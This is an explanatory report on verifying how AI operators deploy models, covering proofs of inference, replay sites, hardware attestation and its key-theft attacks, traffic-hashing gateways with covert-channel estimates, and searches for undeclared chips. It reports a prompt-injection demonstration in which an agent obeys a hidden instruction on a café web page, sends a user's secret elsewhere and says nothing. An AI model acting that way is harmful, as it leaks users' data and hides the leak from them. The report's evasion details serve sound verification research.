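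Solberg measured the loss of quality for Sable, a rival system. Its whole-number model agreed with the ordinary one on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, two models scored within 1.7 points of their ordinary versions. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, including the random choices, and it proved a pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model. A verifier requesting 3,000 a day would have that many within a week, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

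The preprint *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is by an independent researcher and has no connection with Anthropic's team despite its name. It needs no whole-number model because it proves that randomly chosen blocks of the ordinary computation are correct within rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Song chose these settings to detect companies that save money by running a cheaper model throughout. They are far too loose for a check between rival states, since replacing a few words of an answer could change a decision. Lowering both limits to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. The prototype already needs 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

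The conference paper *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that checks samples. The operator commits to a record of the whole computation in a Merkle tree and opens randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the sample can miss a small change.

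| System | Model | Reported speed on one GPU | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Too slow except for small samples |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active | 110 tokens a second | 1,024 tokens; company's own figures |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53–77 tokens a second | 16,000 tokens; company's own figures, code unpublished |
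| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Reveals weights over time; unreviewed preprint |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One proof in 450 seconds | Tolerates large changes by default; unreviewed preprint |

The figures for the start-up Attestable come from Infobae and from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which notes that the company calls them alpha results. Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such systems directly, because they use different hardware, input lengths and levels of security.

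Verifying frontier models remains an open problem for several reasons. FlashProve can handle 400 billion parameters because each token uses only 4% of them and because it ran on a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits. Proving would take more computation for a model that activates a larger share. An average entry in the invented log is three times the length FlashProve can handle, and agents work with much longer records. In Sable, attention, the step that compares every token with the earlier ones, makes up about half the work at 16,384 tokens, and the work for attention grows with the square of the length. Xia and colleagues also found that GPU memory runs out before speed becomes the limit. *NANOZK* might ease the memory problem because it proves each layer of a model separately. Replay is not limited by model size in principle, but the published tests stop at 30 billion parameters.

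### Where two rivals could run a replay

Until proofs can cover frontier models, two rival states would have to replay log entries on real computers. The operator would not send its weights and customers' requests abroad, and the verifier would not trust a replay on the operator's machines. A trusted execution environment, which shields a computation from the machine's owner, only helps if both sides trust the chip's maker, and Cankaya assumes that rival states will not.

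The alternative in Cankaya's proposal is an isolated site inside the prover's own facility, which works as follows:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the entries it wants to examine. They travel over an optical link with a laser on the outside and a receiver without a laser on the inside, so nothing can come back along it.
2. The prover brings the matching entries and the weights into the site, where the computers check them against the hashes.
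3. Each side has its own computers there, and both sets carry out the replay.
4. A gate at the exit compares their results and releases only a verdict in a format agreed in advance, such as pass or fail.

If the prover's computers passed a false entry, the verifier's computers would reject it. If the verifier's computers put a customer's text into the verdict, the output of the prover's computers would not match and the gate would stay shut. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. They jointly inspect only simple parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures. Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both could trust, because researchers have shown that a chip can be sabotaged during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope barely reveals. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides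 of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have managed only very simple chips.

Even pass-or-fail results can leak information. Three thousand results a day amount to only 375 bytes, and at that rate copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 7 million years. But a single bit could answer a question such as whether a particular company appears in a request, and a verifier's computer could signal the answer by failing on purpose. Cankaya would therefore have the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious. The prover would presumably also insist that the verifier's computers never leave the site, since their memory would have held the weights.

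Replay experiments show that honest answers differ more from the replay when the verifier's chips have a different design from those the operator uses to serve customers. This makes small changes to the model harder to detect. If both sides use the operator's type of chip, the test can detect smaller changes, but both then depend on the same manufacturer. The two sets of computers only have to reach the same verdict, though scores close to the threshold will sometimes fall on opposite sides of it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a replay computer does not have to be fast, so it could run slower software that gives more repeatable results.

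No one has yet tested the isolated site in a laboratory, and Cankaya describes the proposal as a working draft meant to attract criticism. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says states could "probably" implement output recomputation securely with a year's notice. It adds that hidden channels may not fall below 1% of traffic, whereas Rinberg and colleagues measured 0.5% in the laboratory. A prover could also build a replica of the site and practise attacks on it in private, but would still have to defeat every layer of the real one at once without being noticed.

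## Using signed hardware reports to show what software ran

Replay tests an answer afterward, on a second set of computers. The operator's own chips could also provide evidence while they work. Many recent processors hold a secret key and can use it to sign a statement of which software they have started, a procedure called remote attestation. If the verifier can trust the signature, attestation shows that a particular machine ran the declared model at a particular time, which replay can't show.

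Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which shields code and data even from the machine's owner. Some Intel and AMD server processors can shield a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a similar mode since the H100. Cloud companies sell the combination as confidential computing, which lets customers keep their data hidden from the provider. A verifier would instead use it to find out what the machine's owner is running.

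### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the verifier wants to know which model is answering the request to rank a report's items by urgency. The server has a main processor (CPU) and a GPU, and the attestation has to cover both:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check the chip's signatures, but only the chip can make them.
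2. When the server starts, each chip checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The CPU starts the shielded virtual machine and hashes its software. The result is the measurement.
4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report of its own, checks it against the manufacturer's certificate, and confirms that the GPU is in its shielded mode.
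5. A start-up program hashes the model's weights and compares the result with a hash stored in the virtual machine's software. If they differ, the model does not load.
6. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce. The CPU signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurement.
7. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with one that it calculated itself from the published code.

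Ansari describes the H100's fused keys and signed firmware. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a service that checks its GPU and model files in this way before accepting any requests.

The measurement is typically a chain of hashes, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). In the simplest version, the processor computes

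*M<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*M*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *c<sub>i</sub>*)

where *H* is the hash function, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the next piece of software and ‖ means that the two are joined. Software that loads later can add to the chain but can't restore an earlier value, so a malicious component cannot remove the trace of its own loading.

The verifier receives one report, from the CPU, and learns about the GPU and the model indirectly. The measured software includes the program that checks the GPU and can also include the expected hash of the model's weights, so removing either would change the measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that not all deployments build in the hash. Without it, the report shows which software started but not which model it loaded.

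| Part of the evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate | A genuine chip signed the report, if nobody has stolen its key | Where the chip is |
| Firmware version | Whether the chip has the latest security updates | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Measurement | Which software the CPU started | What the software can do, unless the verifier has studied its code |
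| GPU mode | The GPU's memory is shielded | What the operator's other GPUs are doing |
| Hash of the weights | Which model the software loaded | How the developer trained it |
| Nonce | The CPU signed after the verifier asked | Whether the same software will run tomorrow |
| Optional extra data | For example, a link to one request and its answer | Who sent the request, and why |

The method in the last row ties the signed report to a specific answer as well as to a machine. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the shielded program hashes the request and answer together and puts the hash in the signed report. The verifier knows that the pair is genuine because the program's code is public and only ever inserts the real request and answer.

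If the operator keeps its code secret, the verifier can only compare the measurement with a value that somebody gave it. A match shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Shiina and colleagues leave users to review the code themselves or rely on an auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could calculate the expected value together by simulating a permitted start-up inside a shielded environment that does not reveal the code.

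Large models are harder to attest because they run on several GPUs at once. In April 2026, Ansari still named the lack of multi-GPU support as the main limit of Nvidia's system. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes newer Blackwell B300 servers, which can shield groups of up to eight GPUs. A customer can verify the CPU's report and each GPU's mode, but the attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the switches between the GPUs, or the routes that it sets. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale serving of the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

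### From a report to a workload certificate

An ordinary attestation describes a machine at start-up. Baker and colleagues propose that chips also sign certificates for the jobs they run, for example to confirm that a given model produced a given text from a given request. They note that developers have already released a limited version as open source. For the invented operator, a certificate might contain

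- the hash of the declared weights;
- the hash of the serving software, including its safety filters;
- the identities of the chips;
- the verifier's latest random number, and the chip-hours used since the previous certificate;
- the root hash of the log entries that the job produced;
- a serial number one higher than the last.

The random number helps the verifier work out when the chips made the certificate, which must have been after the verifier sent the number and before it received the certificate. The verifier therefore does not need to trust the operator's clock.

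If every server of eight chips signed one certificate a minute, the 140,000 serving chips would produce about 25 million certificates a day, each covering some 400 requests. The verifier would have to check about 290 signatures a second, which is easy for ordinary computers. It could then test a statement such as "these chips served this model with these safety filters" for all the declared traffic, whereas replay would test only a sample. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests using this kind of claim in international agreements. He adds that much of the technology exists as a patchwork, and that states cannot make agreements about it until precise standards define a valid claim.

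Certificates could also make it harder to leave the army's requests out of the inference log. If the measured software always writes the log entry before it releases the answer, the operator would have to answer the army from another server or break the attestation to keep a request out of the log.

*KNOX* (2026) proposes signing every step of an agent's run, including each model call and each decision to allow or block an action. Its software derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request, the available tools and the applicable regulations. A signature binds the list to these inputs so nobody can later substitute a more permissive list.

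Serving is easier to certify than research because an operator can publish one serving program, or have an auditor read it, and use it for weeks, while its researchers may change their code every day. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator state which parts of memory hold the weights and which hold the data, and that trusted software on the chips check this. The check is necessary because an operator could disguise a model as ordinary data, but they list it among the unsolved problems. In the invented declaration, certificates could therefore provide much more evidence about the 70% share for customers than about the 20% for research.

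### Working systems and what they cost

Several companies already use attestation to reassure customers about privacy. Shiina and colleagues name Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure, similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which records the expected measurements in a public log. Google rents out shielded virtual machines, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), its Vertex AI service does not offer shielded execution to customers who use Gemini through the API. *Beyond Training* also estimates that providers could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

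Confidential computing slows inference only slightly on recent hardware when the settings are well chosen. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on one server with the protection on and off. Protected inference handled 1–3% less work with well-chosen settings, but 30–40% less with standard software. The slowdown occurs because each operation between the CPU and the GPU takes a fixed amount of extra time, and because traffic between GPUs is encrypted. The fixed delay matters less when the GPU processes many requests together.

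To serve the same customers, the hypothetical operator would need about 1,400 to 4,300 more chips with good settings, or 60,000 to 93,000 more with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so a group without a commercial interest needs to confirm their low figure. They also found that the protection did not affect the GPU's energy use, so a verifier's power meters should still work when it is on.

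Auditors could use the same technology to test models they aren't allowed to see. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a design that loads the test program, the test questions and the weights into a TEE, runs the test, and publishes the result with the hashes of all three. A regulator could require the weights' hash in the audit to match the one in the workload certificates, which would show that the operator is serving the model that passed the test.

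Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, combines shielded inference with a signed log of everything that leaves the shielded machine. For instance, before an agent sends any of a user's data to a website, the software records the data, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a separate TEE, and waits for the log to confirm the entry. In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed without mentioning it, but the leak appeared in the log.

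CORDE also addresses the problem of an operator writing to one log and showing the inspector another, which applies equally to deployment logs. Each log has its own signing key, and the attested inference service reports which log key it is bound to. An inspector who receives entries signed with a different key knows that they come from the wrong log.

In a test of 723 agent tasks with one H100, recording the disclosures added 0.44% to the average time per task. That figure covers only the log, because the comparison system also ran in a TEE. A log on three small servers handled about 877 entries a second. The invented operator receives about 116,000 requests a second, so it would need about 132 such logs to record them all. That seems affordable for an operator of this size, though nobody has tested the design at that scale.

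### Stealing the signing key

All these systems depend on keeping the keys inside the chips secret. Ansari calls the history of Intel's older SGX system cautionary, because researchers repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but not those in the circuits or in permanently stored code.

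In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit access to a server's memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. A CPU encrypts shielded data before sending it to the memory modules, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers opened the server and put a small circuit board between the CPU and a memory module, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

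WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that the CPU's maker relies on to authenticate its reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that never ran, and the report will still pass a check against the manufacturer's certificate. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could make unprotected work on an Nvidia GPU appear protected. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

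That response is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator, since the provider guards the building against strangers. In a deployment declaration, however, the prover owns the building, employs the guards, and can spend months tampering with a server. Baker and colleagues describe such a case, in which a government coordinates chip designers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably insufficient on their own.

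The damage from stolen keys depends on the kind of cheating. If certificates name the server and state its chip-hours, a key stolen from an eight-chip server can account for at most 192 chip-hours a day. Hiding a training run on 10,000 chips would therefore require the keys of 1,250 servers, or 5% of the operator's 25,000. If tampering left a visible trace, such as a broken seal, inspecting 60 randomly chosen servers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered server.

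A single stolen key could hide an army office's 100,000 requests a day, which use only about 34 chip-hours. Sixty inspections would have a 0.24% chance of finding the server. The attacker needs access only once and can remove the circuit board used in the attack afterwards, so inspectors would have to rely on seals or cameras to show that the server had been opened. They would also need a list of declared chips, because otherwise the operator could use a key from any genuine server bought elsewhere.

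*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that attestation moves trust to the chip maker and does not remove the need for it. Even if a chip's own key is unbroken, whoever controls the maker's signing keys could certify a chip that does not exist. This is one reason a state may reject evidence from its rival's chips.

### Harder chips or no shared chips

Researchers disagree about what to do next. One proposal is to make the hardware much harder to tamper with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called FlexHEG, which would seal an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt them, record them and sign claims about them. If sensors detected an attempt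 to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys.

Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source, so both sides could inspect it, and both would monitor its production. The chip's owner or a group of states could set rules for the device to enforce. One rule would let a model leave a device only in encrypted form, readable only by approved devices that apply the required safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could use this to show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres. This would come closer to supporting the invented operator's claim about military targets than ordinary attestation can, although an army could still send requests to a civilian data centre.

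Supporters of this approach argue that weaker protection allows cheap attacks. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that monitoring is hard to secure without protection at the hardware level. It dismisses purely mathematical proofs as requiring far too much computation. FlashProve and similar systems have weakened that objection, but only for small samples.

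According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, a feature many of the experts they interviewed recommended. They also found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Inspectors could check for hidden changes to the chips by taking a random sample apart layer by layer, scanning them with microscopes, and comparing the circuits with the published design.

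The disadvantages are time and money. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough chips would take about four more. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use, replacing the invented operator's chips would cost $6 billion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* observes that writers on verification often praise hardware for its robustness but stress the long wait for it.

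The opposing view is that rival states will never trust the same complex chip, however well its designers protect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that both sides would need confidence in every company in the supply chain, including memory makers, and says it is unclear what would create that confidence. Open-source processors exist, but they are far slower than AI chips.

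At the replay site that Cankaya proposes, each side would bring its own computers, so the two sides would not need a shared chip. The site would work with existing AI chips and would not depend on signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone, but both sides would have to guard it and check the wiring. One objection to an online draft of the proposal, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, was that the two states must at least trust a common system for tracking chips, because a secret data centre would bypass every check. The draft's author accepted this and treated it as a separate problem.

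| | Attestation on current chips | FlexHEG | Cankaya's duplicate computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chip maker and its keys | An open design, its production and its enclosure | Simple parts that both can inspect |
| Hardware needed | Recent CPUs and GPUs | New devices around the AI chips | Existing chips and a guarded site |
| What it can check | All work on chips that report | All work on chips with the device | Samples of logged work |
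| State of development | In commercial use for privacy | Proposed design | Working draft |

The two proposals are closer than they look, because both need people on site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the FlexHEG design, accepts that states probably could not fully trust the tamper protection without some inspections. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme between these positions, with simple, specialised verification devices in ordinary data centres and one data centre that both sides have checked. They think it might be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

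For an agreement in the next few years, the argument against relying on a shared chip seems stronger, because key theft has been demonstrated and hardened chips do not yet exist at scale. Attestation would still be useful as an extra layer, since a cheating operator would have to open servers and forge certificates as well as defeat the replay check. A regulator could rely on it much more when overseeing a company in the same country, because the two can usually agree on a chip maker and the company faces fines or prosecution for tampering.

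### What a valid report leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, attestation shows which code ran but not what it was used for. The measurement and the model hash are the same whether a hospital administrator or an army officer sends the request. A certificate can show that a safety filter ran on both requests, but not that the filter would have recognised a list of targets.

Attestation also shows nothing about a chip that sends no report. The operator could provide flawless certificates for its 140,000 serving chips and switch off the shielded mode on some of the others. It could also run a forbidden job on a certified server and then withhold that certificate. Baker and colleagues list several ways to prevent this:

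- Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the operator can't reset. A server that signs one a minute would reach 10,080 in a week, so if the operator handed over 10,050, the verifier would know that 30 were missing.
- A chip could hold its certificates in memory and prove that it had never lost power.
- The verifier could add up the chip-hours in all the certificates and compare the total with what the known chips can provide.
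- Chips could lose most of their functions unless the verifier regularly confirmed that it had received their certificates.

The last method would let the verifier shut down its rival's data centres by withholding the confirmation. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a few of the prover's own chips give the confirmation and the verifier only watches the messages to and from them. The counter and the memory check work only on chips that run the agreed software, so an operator could avoid them by using other chips. The verifier can detect this by comparing chip-hours, as long as it knows how many chips there are.

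## Looking for computing that was not declared

Suppose the invented operator declares its 200,000 chips honestly but puts another 100, with a copy of the declared model, in a shipping container at an army base. Every listed customer is real, every log entry matches its hash, replays reproduce the answers, and the declared chips sign valid certificates. The earlier checks would miss the container because they test only what the operator presents to the verifier. At the operator's average of 1.2 chip-seconds per request, the container could answer about 7 million requests a day, some 70 times as many as the army office in the earlier examples sends.

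Hidden work can also run inside the declared data centre, on chips that the operator reports as doing something else. The verifier has an advantage there because it knows how many chips the data centre has.

### Adding up the chip-hours

The operator's known chips provide 4.8 million chip-hours a day, and each confirmed use leaves fewer for hidden work. Heim and colleagues used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a cloud customer consumes. Baker and colleagues extended the term to comparing the total supply with all confirmed uses.

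Measuring the supply is fairly easy. An electricity meter on each server shows when its chips are running, and inspectors can look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Estimating how many chip-hours the confirmed work should have taken is harder. The verifier can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the length of the texts, but chips seldom run at their peak speed. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization (the share of peak speed in use) ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

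One method assumes that the operator works efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the serving work takes 1.21 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> a second, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. If the verifier assumes 10% utilization, the work should take 3.36 million chip-hours, which matches the operator's declaration. If the operator's engineers secretly reach 12%, the work takes only 2.8 million. The other 560,000 chip-hours, equal to about 23,000 chips running all day, are free for hidden work, and the verifier sees no discrepancy. If the verifier instead assumes 12% and an honest operator reaches only 10%, the same 560,000 chip-hours look like a violation.

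Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier estimate utilization on the high side and help honest operators reach that level, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this help would give technology to a rival. They also describe two other methods that the verifier can partly combine with this one.

| Method | What the verifier adds up | How an operator could hide work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient operation | Chip-hours | Run the declared work more efficiently than the verifier thinks possible |
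| Estimate operations from power | Electricity used, times the operations a chip performs per unit of energy | Claim an allowance for repeated calculations that it did not make |
| Match each job's power and traffic pattern | Chip-hours whose readings fit a confirmed job | Squeeze a job into fewer chip-hours but keep its pattern |

The allowance for repeated calculations is necessary because chips often recalculate intermediate results during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the verifier accepts that ratio, an operator that does not recalculate can use the other 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for undeclared work. Ordinary inference involves no such repetition, so the power method works better for the share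 of computing used for serving than for the share used for research. Even for serving, the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the cooling and the age of the chip.

None of these methods deals well with the 10% that the operator declared as "other work", because they rely on operation counts and replays designed for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators move such work to ordinary processors, develop a separate check for each type of job, or show the verifier any work that isn't sensitive. They add that a large AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations could be suspicious.

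Baker and colleagues conclude that outside sensors best suit agreements in which a small undeclared share does little harm. For the invented operator, an error of 5% equals 10,000 chips, which could train a model above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in about a month. Accounting might therefore limit the size of a hidden training run, but it could not detect the army's requests, which use 34 chip-hours out of 4.8 million.

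### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

Undeclared computing is of little use to the operator unless its results leave the data centre. If network taps cover every cable between the data centre and the outside, the verifier can demand that the operator explain any data sent out.

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a gateway that would hash this traffic. Data travels in packets, each with contents and a header that holds technical details such as port numbers. A sender can hide messages in these details. For example, using port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 transmits one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway therefore cleans the traffic as well as hashing it:

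1. The operator's device and the verifier's device generate random numbers together, by the same coin-flip method that the two sides could use to pick log entries.
2. A component called an active warden replaces the free choices in each header with these numbers and sets unused bits to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the gaps between them.
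4. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre.
5. A device that the operator relies on re-times the hashes, so that the hashing processor cannot send the verifier anything extra through their timing.
6. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of what the other side's devices send. The operator recomputes the hashes, and the verifier checks that the re-timing device has not altered them.

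The warden uses random numbers so that outsiders can't predict the header values and hijack connections. As at Cankaya's replay site, neither side has to trust the other's processors.

The operator keeps the packets' contents and must produce them when the verifier challenges a hash. Suppose each packet carries one token, the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge to that hash, the operator has to supply both requests and both answers, and a replay has to reproduce the 150 packets exactly.

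Hashing answers at the gateway addresses the main weakness of the inference log, which is that the operator decides what goes into it. If the operator leaves out the army's requests, the gateway still hashes the answers, and the operator has no legitimate record to match those hashes. The verifier detects the omission only if it challenges one of them, so the chance of detection is the same as for random checks of the log. The gateway also does not establish who the customer is, so the operator could still hide the army's requests by logging them under a hospital's account.

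### What can still leak out

The gateway does not change the words of an answer. As the replay experiments showed, a check that tolerates rounding differences lets through about 0.1 bit of hidden information per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for a large cluster that serves customers at full capacity:

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second (40 Mbit/s)

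Copying out a one-terabyte model (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) at 40 megabits per second would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. This assumes the operator controls every answer.

Many forbidden results are much smaller than a model. A list of 1,000 targets at 100 bits each is 100,000 bits, which would take 2.5 milliseconds to send at the worst-case rate. Cankaya and colleagues describe three other channels.

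| Channel | Worst case | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in answers | 40 Mbit/s | Exact replay, or noise added to the token scores |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second on one 100-gigabit link | A fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high, with no figure given | A fixed order set by the warden |
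| Answers cut short by faked hardware faults | About 1,000 bits a day | Checks for unusual failure rates, or fake failures added by the warden |

The first remedy for the word channel is to make replay exact. If the operator logs all its batches, seeds and software settings, the verifier can repeat the calculation on identical hardware or on a software simulation of it. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

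The other remedy is for the warden to add just enough noise to the model's token scores to hide any rounding differences. For each token, the cluster would send the warden about 50 scores, and the warden would pick the token and send it back. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token, but they say only that it should work in principle.

They had not validated the gateway in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They argue that the parts already exist, since stock exchanges and military networks use similar equipment, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to plan such systems. Technical demonstrations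 were still at an early stage, and the field lacked people and money.

The design also depends on all data leaving the building through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues list radio signals, power lines and heat as other possible routes, which inspectors would have to rule out separately. The gateway does not restrict incoming text, so an army could hide a request inside an ordinary customer's prompt. Even with all the remedies, an operator could use faked faults to send out the list of 1,000 targets in about 100 days. That rate is too slow for most military purposes, but it is enough to send a short answer to an important question.

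### Checking what the memory holds

A model must be in a machine's memory while it runs, so a verifier could test the memory directly. In a memory challenge, a device close to the server requests the data at a random location and times the reply. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, faster than any disk. An operator that had moved the declared weights to a disk to make room for another model would reply too slowly.

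A verifier could also check that a machine has no spare memory for hidden computing by filling the memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then asking for pieces of it. If an operator secretly kept a tenth of the memory for itself, a tenth of the data would be missing, and 50 requests for randomly chosen pieces would expose this with a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 99.5%.

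Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. Testing each chip for half an hour a week would take up about 0.3% of the operator's capacity. The larger difficulty is that fast networks let one machine read another's memory almost as quickly as its own, so the verifier would need to disconnect neighbouring machines during the test or put a probe close to every server. A clean result also applies only to the moment of the test, since the operator could load a forbidden model an hour later. The test therefore seems most useful for surprise checks on chips declared idle and for clearing machines between jobs.

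### Sites that nobody declared

A verifier looking for undeclared sites can start by tracing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

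An ownership record does not show where a chip is or whether it is running. Even a 1% error in the worldwide count would be about 200,000 chips, as many as the hypothetical operator declares. But Epoch AI looked only for large sites that were visible in public sources, so a government could probably locate many more.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record chips as they leave these factories and later check that they arrived where they should. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture until their owners destroy them, and possibly exempting owners of small quantities. This exemption would make the system cheaper, but it might also exempt the chips in the container at the army base.

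Satellites and electricity data can help find chips missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten measure each site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The last column of the table uses the invented operator's figure of 1.2 chip-seconds per request.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Requests it could answer in a day |
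|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | 720 million |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 72 million |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 7.2 million |

In the satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They warn that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of about that size. The verifier would also need the electricity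 companies' help, and a rival government could refuse it.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding a site near the upper end would be difficult. This is a serious gap even for rules on training, given how much training 10,000 chips can do in a month.

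*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could be concealed on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day, and technicians could not reach the machines.

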